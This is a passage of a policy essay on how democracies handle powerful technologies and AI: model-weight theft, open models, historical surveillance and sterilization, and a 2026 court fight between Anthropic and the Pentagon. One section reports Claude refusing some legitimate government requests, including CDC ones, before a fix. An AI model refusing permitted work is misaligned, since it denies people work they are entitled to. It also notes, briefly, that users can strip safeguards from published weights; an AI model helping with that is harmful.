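A thief can steal even a model that a company has never released. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a large hard drive, and a thief who copied them would get the finished model without doing the research. But the thief's country would still need chips to run it, so a lead in compute is harder to steal than a lead in models.

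Companies also publish model weights. AISI points out that users can then remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. Publishing weights matters a great deal for crime and terrorism, but it may reduce the United States' lead over China only slightly. On December 3 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese developers already had a better model. The same November rule that restricted remote access to chips also removed a January 2025 export classification for model weights.

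Protecting a lead can make a company less accountable. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible because people outside the company need the withheld evidence to judge how close AI is to improving itself.

### Robots, drones and open models

China leads in installing industrial robots, at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. Other democracies do better than the United States, and South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and need little AI, so these figures mainly measure how good a country is at making and using machinery. Robots that have to cope with unfamiliar surroundings are much less reliable, and Caixin Global cites a success rate of 12 percent on real-world tasks.

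The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones. Ukraine produces millions of military drones a year and has learned to use them in combat, but many of the drones' motors, batteries and other parts come from China. The United States leads in large and expensive military drones. In a long war that destroyed thousands of cheap drones every day, China's factories might matter more than a few months' lead in software.

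American companies have the most popular closed AI systems outside China, but Chinese companies have taken over the market for open ones. A timeline of major open-weight releases in Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) includes only American and French models in 2023 and only Chinese ones in 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that China's best open models overtook America's in late 2024. China's lead is larger in users than in performance, because people who want an open model tend to choose the best one, even if it is only slightly better.

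Price also helps. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. Many businesses don't need the extra three points. But China gains less power over other countries by giving models away than it would by selling access to them. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides, whereas an American company can cut off customers of its closed model.

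### Enhancing human brains

American companies such as Neuralink and Synchron are among the leaders in brain-computer interfaces and have tested implants in small numbers of people. China has also begun human trials, and in 2025 its government set a goal of building a globally competitive industry by 2030. None of these implants makes a healthy person more intelligent. Democracies generally regulate them as medical devices, so a company would have to show that the benefits of enhancement justified the risks of brain surgery. Some also protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from a former senator's brain. California and Colorado have extended their privacy laws to cover such data.

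The United States also leads in selling genetic selection for intelligence, largely because no federal law forbids it. Companies such as Herasight and Nucleus Genomics offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Shai Carmi's research group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-ranked of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average, though better genetic data should increase this. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions that its regulator has approved, and Germany's law is stricter still. China also limits embryo testing to medical purposes, and in 2019 it imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies. Parents in Britain or Germany who want to select for intelligence may therefore have to go to the United States.

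## How democracies used earlier powerful technologies

The United States built the first atomic bombs and later secretly collected its own citizens' messages and phone records. Decades before anyone could rank embryos, the United States and Sweden also sterilized tens of thousands of people, partly in the hope of making their populations more intelligent. Both countries kept holding elections throughout, so these cases test the preservation claim on democratic principles other than elections, and show how long a democracy takes to restore those principles after a failure.

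### Building and using the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, but very few of its workers knew they were building a bomb. The army hid the spending in its general budget, and only a few congressional leaders learned of the bomb before the war ended. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, asked about one of the project's sites, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman received his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

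Some secrecy was unavoidable, since Germany might have been building a bomb too. But secrecy also kept objections from reaching President Truman, who had to decide whether to use the bomb. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use it unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went up through the army, and Truman apparently never saw it. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year, most of them civilians.

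The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman expected the atomic bomb to be used on a purely military target. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson's notes on his briefings never mention telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement called the target "Nagasaki Naval Base." The omission from the notes is weak evidence, because Stimson could have told Truman without writing it down. But on August 10, the day after the second bombing, Truman forbade any more atomic attacks without his express approval and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing another 100,000 people. If Wellerstein is right, secrecy weakened civilian control even though a civilian was nominally in charge.

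For the next four years only the United States had the bomb. At the United Nations in June 1946, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto over penalties, and was already working on a bomb of its own. Like the Chinese critics of Amodei's plan, Soviet officials saw little reason to hold back for a rival that meant to keep its lead in the meantime.

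When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Truman did not use this monopoly to force a settlement, and American and British aircraft flew in food and coal instead. This is some evidence that a democracy can be the only country with a terrible weapon and not try to rule the world. But the United States had only about 50 bombs that year, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, so Truman never had to decide what to do with a decisive strategic advantage.

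The Soviet Union used prisoners to mine uranium and build its weapons plants, and it hid a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals for more than thirty years. American officials also hid risks from people they exposed to radiation. Doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without properly informing them, and officials assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout was harmless. Congress began compensating people harmed by fallout in 1990, about four decades late. Soviet citizens had no comparable way to make their government compensate them. However, the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war is the United States, a democracy.

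### One person's authority to launch

In 1946 Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. Manhattan Project scientists lobbied for civilian control and won. The Atomic Energy Act set up a civilian commission but, according to the London Review of Books, also gave the president unsupervised authority over the bomb. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) quotes the law, which lets the president release weapons to the military for whatever use the president "deems necessary in the interest of national defense."

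At first, the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons restrained the generals. In 1948 Truman refused to let the armed forces take custody of the bombs, telling advisers that they wiped out women and children and were not ordinary military weapons. Missiles later cut the time for a decision to minutes, and speed became the main reason for leaving it to one person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the president can ask military advisers for their views, but they must then carry out the president's order. An earlier edition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, stated that the president does not need their agreement or that of Congress.

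In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Officers may still refuse an illegal order, but a system that has to respond within minutes leaves little time for the kind of refusal that damaged Nixon that year.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that the president's power to launch nuclear weapons alone has undermined the separation of powers. The constitution requires Congress to declare war, but Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports Scarry's observation that Congress has not formally done so since atomic weapons were invented. In *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills (2010) argues more broadly that the bomb transformed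 the presidency and turned the government into a national security state. In 2008, Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned much as Wills fears, defending broad wartime powers by pointing out that a president could launch a devastating nuclear attack without calling Congress or checking with the courts.

Coffey (2011) objects that Wills attributes everything to one cause, and cites Alexander Hamilton's remark that war naturally strengthens the executive. A reply from the Carnegie Endowment similarly questions whether Americans would reform the secret practices Wills dislikes even if terrorists could never get nuclear weapons. But it agrees with Wills that a five-minute launch decision is hard to reconcile with Congress's sole power to authorize war.

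Other limits on the president kept working. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no such power, and he returned the mills. His control of nuclear weapons did not help him keep them, because he could not use such weapons against a court. His party lost the presidential election that November and handed over power peacefully.

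Scarry's argument is therefore much stronger about war than about government at home. Even in war, lack of time is only sometimes a reason for a president to decide alone. A president has minutes to respond to incoming missiles but may have days to consider a first strike. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* notes that presidents have informally consulted congressional leaders when the matter was not urgent.

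Bills introduced in 2017 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have required a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike. The New York Review of Books calls the proposal constitutionally necessary. DiPippa writes in *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* that in November 2017 a congressional committee considered limiting the president's launch power for the first time in over forty years. Opponents worry that allies would have less faith in American protection if it depended on a vote in Congress. The bills did not become law, so the president still holds the launch power under an arrangement Congress made in 1946.

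### Reading telegrams and opening letters

A government can use surveillance against its own citizens more easily than it can use a nuclear weapon. In August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima bombing, army officers asked telegraph companies for access to international messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed anyway, apparently after the attorney general promised to protect them from lawsuits.

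A Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed this arrangement thirty years later. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how the NSA took over the program, code-named SHAMROCK, and in its later years reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. From the early 1960s, the agency also intercepted the international communications of Americans on its watch lists, which came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. It had no warrants for either program. Its top lawyer argued that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches did not apply to this kind of foreign intelligence.

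Other agencies did more of their spying inside the country. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at its headquarters, and at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organization, for over 25 years, even though a report in the first year said the group tended to avoid Communist activities. Army agents went to a schoolchildren's Halloween party in Washington because they suspected a dissident might be there.

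Presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, allowed agencies to collect essentially political intelligence and sometimes encouraged it. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked the FBI to search its files for the names of people who worked for his opponent in the 1964 election. The Senate's Church Committee concluded that checks and balances had failed, because the executive set few rules, Congress asked few questions, and most of the issues never reached a court.

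Once Congress and the public learned about the programs, the government ended or restricted them fairly quickly. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned the legality of the NSA's watch lists. Press reports about CIA spying led the Senate to create Church's committee in January 1975, and SHAMROCK ended that May. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve or reject wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

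East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people. The FBI used some of the same methods, including anonymous attempts to break up marriages. But the Senate could publish what the FBI had done while the agency was still operating, whereas East Germans could read their files only after bringing down their government.

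### A secret meaning for "relevant"

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), Bush renewed the authorization every 30 to 45 days until 2006, when the government asked the FISA court to approve the program instead.

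The request relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation. Government lawyers argued that nearly everyone's phone records were relevant, because analysts could find unknown terrorists' contacts only by searching all the records together. The court heard only the government's side and agreed. It published no explanation of its legal reasoning until August 2013. Congress had renewed Section 215 in March 2006 after a public debate in which no one mentioned the plan, so voters could read the law but could not know how the government would interpret it.

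The court's rules let an analyst search for a number only after an official found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. In a hypothetical case where each phone had 100 contacts and no contacts overlapped, one search could reach 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 phones, or just over a million.

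The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw no evidence of bad faith by the officials who ran the program. When it looked at counterterrorism investigations of threats to the United States, it found none whose outcome the program had clearly changed. This supports Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy protects mistakes, since outsiders could have asked for evidence of success much earlier if they had known about the program. The board was supposed to oversee such programs, but it had no members from early 2008 until August 2012.

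In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents about the agency's bulk collection of phone records. Prosecutors charged him with espionage, and he took refuge in Russia. His documents gave the American Civil Liberties Union the proof it needed to challenge the program in court. In February of that year, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had spied on them. In May 2015 three appeals judges unanimously ruled for the ACLU, calling the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). They found that Congress had not authorized the program but did not decide whether it was constitutional (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015). In June Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

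Another program that Snowden exposed is still in use. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that the program covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year and that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

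Section 702 expired in June 2026, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders let the collection continue until March 17, 2027. Critics want a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to renew the law through the annual defense bill before a new Congress that is more likely to reform it takes office. Voters at least know about this program, unlike the one debated in 2006.

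### Sterilizing people to raise intelligence

Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by controlling who had children. Many of its supporters thought people inherited "feeble-mindedness," a vague diagnosis that doctors gave to people with low test scores and to some who were merely poor or had sex outside marriage. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. Together, the states sterilized more than 60,000 people, roughly a third of them in California.

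Virginia passed its sterilization law in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, for a test case. Her foster parents had committed her after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. Her lawyer, a former director of the institution, called no witnesses. The lower courts ruled against her, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Buck's small daughter, who later made her school's honor roll.

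Biologists already had reason to think sterilization would achieve little. Suppose, as many eugenicists did, that low intelligence came from one recessive gene, meaning that a child had to inherit it from both parents. Most people with a single copy would seem normal and would keep passing it on. If *q* is the gene's original frequency and no affected person has children, its frequency after *n* generations is

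*q* ÷ (1 + *nq*).

A condition that affects 1 person in 100 has a *q* of 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Reducing its frequency to 1 person in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation like this in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*. The real prospects were worse, because intelligence depends on many genes and on how children grow up.

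The Catholic Church condemned compulsory sterilization in 1930, and several state courts struck down their states' laws. In 1942 the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that targeted repeat criminals, but it has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Virginia repealed its law in 1974. It apologized in 2002, after Buck's death in 1983, and agreed to compensate survivors in 2015.

Sweden passed its first sterilization law in 1934, broadened it in 1941 and ended the policy in 1975. Doctors sterilized about 63,000 people under these laws, more than nine in ten of them women. Many had agreed freely, but government investigators later estimated that officials had forced or pressured well over 20,000. Some women had to accept sterilization before they could leave an institution or have an abortion. Sweden had about a twentieth of America's population, so it probably coerced a larger share of its people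 than America did. It began paying compensation in 1999, two years after newspaper articles caused an international scandal.

Nazi Germany's 1933 sterilization law drew partly on an American model. German doctors sterilized about 400,000 people in less than twelve years. From 1939 the regime also murdered at least 200,000 people with disabilities, which neither Sweden nor any American state did. But autocracy did not always lead to eugenics. The Soviet government turned against the movement around 1930 and ran no comparable program.

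### Why correction took so long

| Practice | Began | Public knowledge | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram interception | 1945 | 1975 | Ended in 1975, new law in 1978 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | Ended in 2015 |
| Sterilization in Virginia | 1924 | From the start | Law repealed in 1974 |
| Sterilization in Sweden | 1934 | From the start | Ended in 1975 |
| President's sole launch authority | 1946 | From early on | None |

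Secrecy caused most of the delay in correcting surveillance. A newspaper described the phone program in 2006, but the government would not confirm it. After Snowden provided proof, Congress ended the program in two years. Officials rarely revealed the secrets themselves. In 1971, for instance, burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to reporters.

Publicity did much less to help people with little political power. Sterilization was public policy from the start, yet it lasted fifty years in Virginia and about forty in Sweden. Its victims were mostly poor, and many lived in institutions whose staff decided when they could leave. In the American South, many Black victims could not vote until 1965. Foreigners have even less influence, and the limits Congress placed on surveillance after 1975 and 2013 mainly protect Americans.

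Emergencies also helped start these practices, but the practices continued after the emergencies ended. The army began collecting telegrams just as the war was ending, and the president's launch authority survived the end of the Cold War. Officials take the blame if something goes wrong after they give up an emergency power, but they seldom face consequences for the harm it does if they keep it.

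If democracies handle AI as they handled these technologies, they will probably keep holding elections but mistreat some people for ten to fifty years before mostly ending the mistreatment. That would be far better than what happened in Nazi Germany or East Germany. But critics would have to keep enough power to win after decades of losing, and AI might prevent that.

These cases could make democracies look worse than they are, because historians remember scandals better than restraint. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military laboratories and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth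 until 1992.

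## How democracies are using and restraining AI now

In February 2026 the United States government ordered its agencies to stop using an AI company's products after the company refused to let the military use its model for two purposes. A judge blocked the order within a month, but another court later upheld part of the government's actions. The case directly tests the preservation claim, because a president, several judges and a company disagreed about who may set limits on frontier AI. Most AI laws that democracies have passed limit companies and do much less to limit armies, intelligence agencies and immigration officers, who already use AI.

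### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms of use for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter the model or switch it off once the military had a copy.

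In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, one on weapons and one on surveillance. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address."

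As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency wants a file on each of 340 million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to write one. The agency would have to employ about 170,000 analysts for a year. If an AI system could write each file for ten cents, the files would cost $34 million in total. If the agency had bought all the underlying records legally, it might not break any law.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that using the act would have implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

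### What the government did

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ban would have applied even to a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

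A supply chain risk label is meant to protect the military from suppliers that might sabotage its equipment or hide spying tools in it. The government based its case for applying the label to Anthropic on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

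The government did not behave as though it expected sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and news reports cited by the court said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence to explain the difference, though an official might reasonably want such a model for checking software but distrust it in a weapon.

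### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to do the same in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict, with humans making the final decisions.

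On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the law. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

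On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously alter a system. The 2018 law in the appeals case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this law requires no bad motive, so training Claude to refuse some tasks was enough. Anthropic argued that it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off, but the judges answered that the company shapes every new version and the military can't use old versions forever.

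The majority had some evidence that refusals could cause trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

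Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage," she thought the word covered only deliberate deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every leading American AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so a defense secretary could threaten any of them with the same label.

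On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

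### Who should decide

The government holds that elected leaders should decide how to defend the country. The appeals court wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must" weigh the risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The government's position is a democratic one, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would object if a different company refused to let its AI help defend an ally because its owner sympathized with the attacker.

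Anthropic holds that a company may refuse to supply its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He did not ask for the power to stop the military from using another company's AI.

Lin's ruling respects both principles by letting the government buy from a more willing company while forbidding it to punish the unwilling one. This compromise depends on competition, because a refusal by the only company with a model good enough to win a war would amount to a veto. But if several companies had such models and one of them always agreed, a refusal would not prevent anything. Like Elliot Richardson's resignation in 1973, Anthropic's refusal mainly forced the government to argue in public for something it might otherwise have settled in private.

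"All lawful uses" is also a weaker promise than it sounds, because the executive usually interprets the law first, sometimes in secret, as it did with Americans' phone records. Congress could settle the matter by banning or expressly authorizing the two disputed uses, and voters would then know who had made the decision.

### Buying data and scanning faces

American agencies already buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data for sale. Many phone apps collect their users' locations for advertisers, and brokers resell the records. The records usually identify a phone by a number instead of its owner's name, but a phone that is at one house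 every night and at one office every weekday is easy to match to a person.

After an inspector general found in 2023 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had broken privacy rules, the agency said it no longer bought phone location data. In the fall of 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was again buying access to a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones. The site also revealed that a data company owned by airlines had sold passengers' travel records to immigration and border agencies. Legislators objected, and in November the company said it would end the sales. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require warrants for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

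ICE also uses AI to choose and identify people. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the software company Palantir $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that combines government records to help officers decide whom to deport and track who has left the country. Officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan someone's face and search for a match among some 200 million government photographs.

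People can't refuse the scan, and the government may keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens, according to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media obtained. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told his committee's staff that an officer could trust a match over a birth certificate. A wrong match could therefore lead officers to arrest a citizen who was carrying proof of citizenship. Illinois and Chicago sued over the app in January 2026, alleging that officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

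British police use facial recognition more openly. London's Metropolitan Police parks camera vans in busy streets and compares everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, or over 3,000 scans for each arrest. It counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but the pattern is a good reason to keep checking for it.

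No British statute deals specifically with facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, within the limits of privacy and human rights law. The government began consulting the public on a dedicated law in December 2025, then announced in January, before any such law existed, that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Still, Londoners can read how many faces the police scanned and how many mistakes they admitted, whereas Americans learned about Mobile Fortify from leaked emails.

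### Autonomous weapons

A Pentagon directive, whose latest published version dates from January 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before use.

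"Appropriate" can mean a decision someone makes well before the attack. A commander might release a group of drones programmed to destroy any tank they find in a certain valley over the next six hours. The commander has used judgment about the place, time and target, but nobody approves each strike. Anthropic's contract was therefore stricter than the government's policy. The Pentagon can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need, and a defense secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

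The Pentagon plans to combine its drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command. DefenseScoop (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets a target for the command to begin work by October 1, 2027. Congress could more easily question one responsible commander than officials spread across several services. But Forethought warns against giving one person control of enough AI weapons to stage a coup, and a single command would make that concentration of control easier unless the Pentagon divided authority within it.

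International rules are further away. On November 21, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country can block a treaty there.

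The United States, the leading AI democracy, is closer to Russia than to the many democracies that want a binding treaty on these weapons. This makes it harder to argue that democratic leadership will automatically produce stricter rules. The American position does not prove that the United States will use the weapons badly, since a country that expects to obey a treaty may still oppose it for fear that its enemies will cheat.

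### Rules for companies and rules for the state

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that limits both companies and governments. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including:

- scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or profile
- building facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
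- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons

The act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public, except to look for missing people and certain serious criminals or to prevent a terrorist attack. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one.

The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A police force that put facial recognition cameras in a city square would have to follow the rules above, but an intelligence service that installed the same cameras solely for national security would not. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, but enforcing them depends on courts learning what the service had done.

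Hungary tested the EU's AI Act almost immediately, when its parliament voted in March 2025 to let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Legal experts said this broke the act. Tens of thousands of people marched anyway in June. The act did less to stop the government than voters did when they removed it from office in April 2026.

American states have focused on regulating AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for a first violation can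 reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

These fines are small for the companies they apply to. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them. Publicity may be a stronger penalty. None of the three laws would stop a president or governor from using AI to watch political opponents.

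The federal government has mostly relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that describes four layers of checks on AI companies, with roles for outside evaluators and for independent oversight by a board. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start."

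Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI, though by mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan House draft from June would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A single national law would be simpler for companies to follow, but if Congress replaced the state laws with something weaker, companies would face fewer binding limits than they do now.

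| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's bans | In force since February 2025 | Companies, police and other public bodies, with an exemption for national security |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier AI companies |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier AI companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier AI companies |
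| White House Accord | Voluntary | The six companies that signed |
| Pentagon directive on autonomy | Policy that the Pentagon can change | The military |

In the United States, the strongest limits on the state's use of AI are therefore older ones, such as the Constitution and the surveillance laws of the 1970s. Lin relied on the First and Fifth Amendments, which date from 1791. The amendments protected Anthropic well, but they do not address an agency that buys location data or a weapon that chooses its own targets.

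### What outsiders can see of the strongest models

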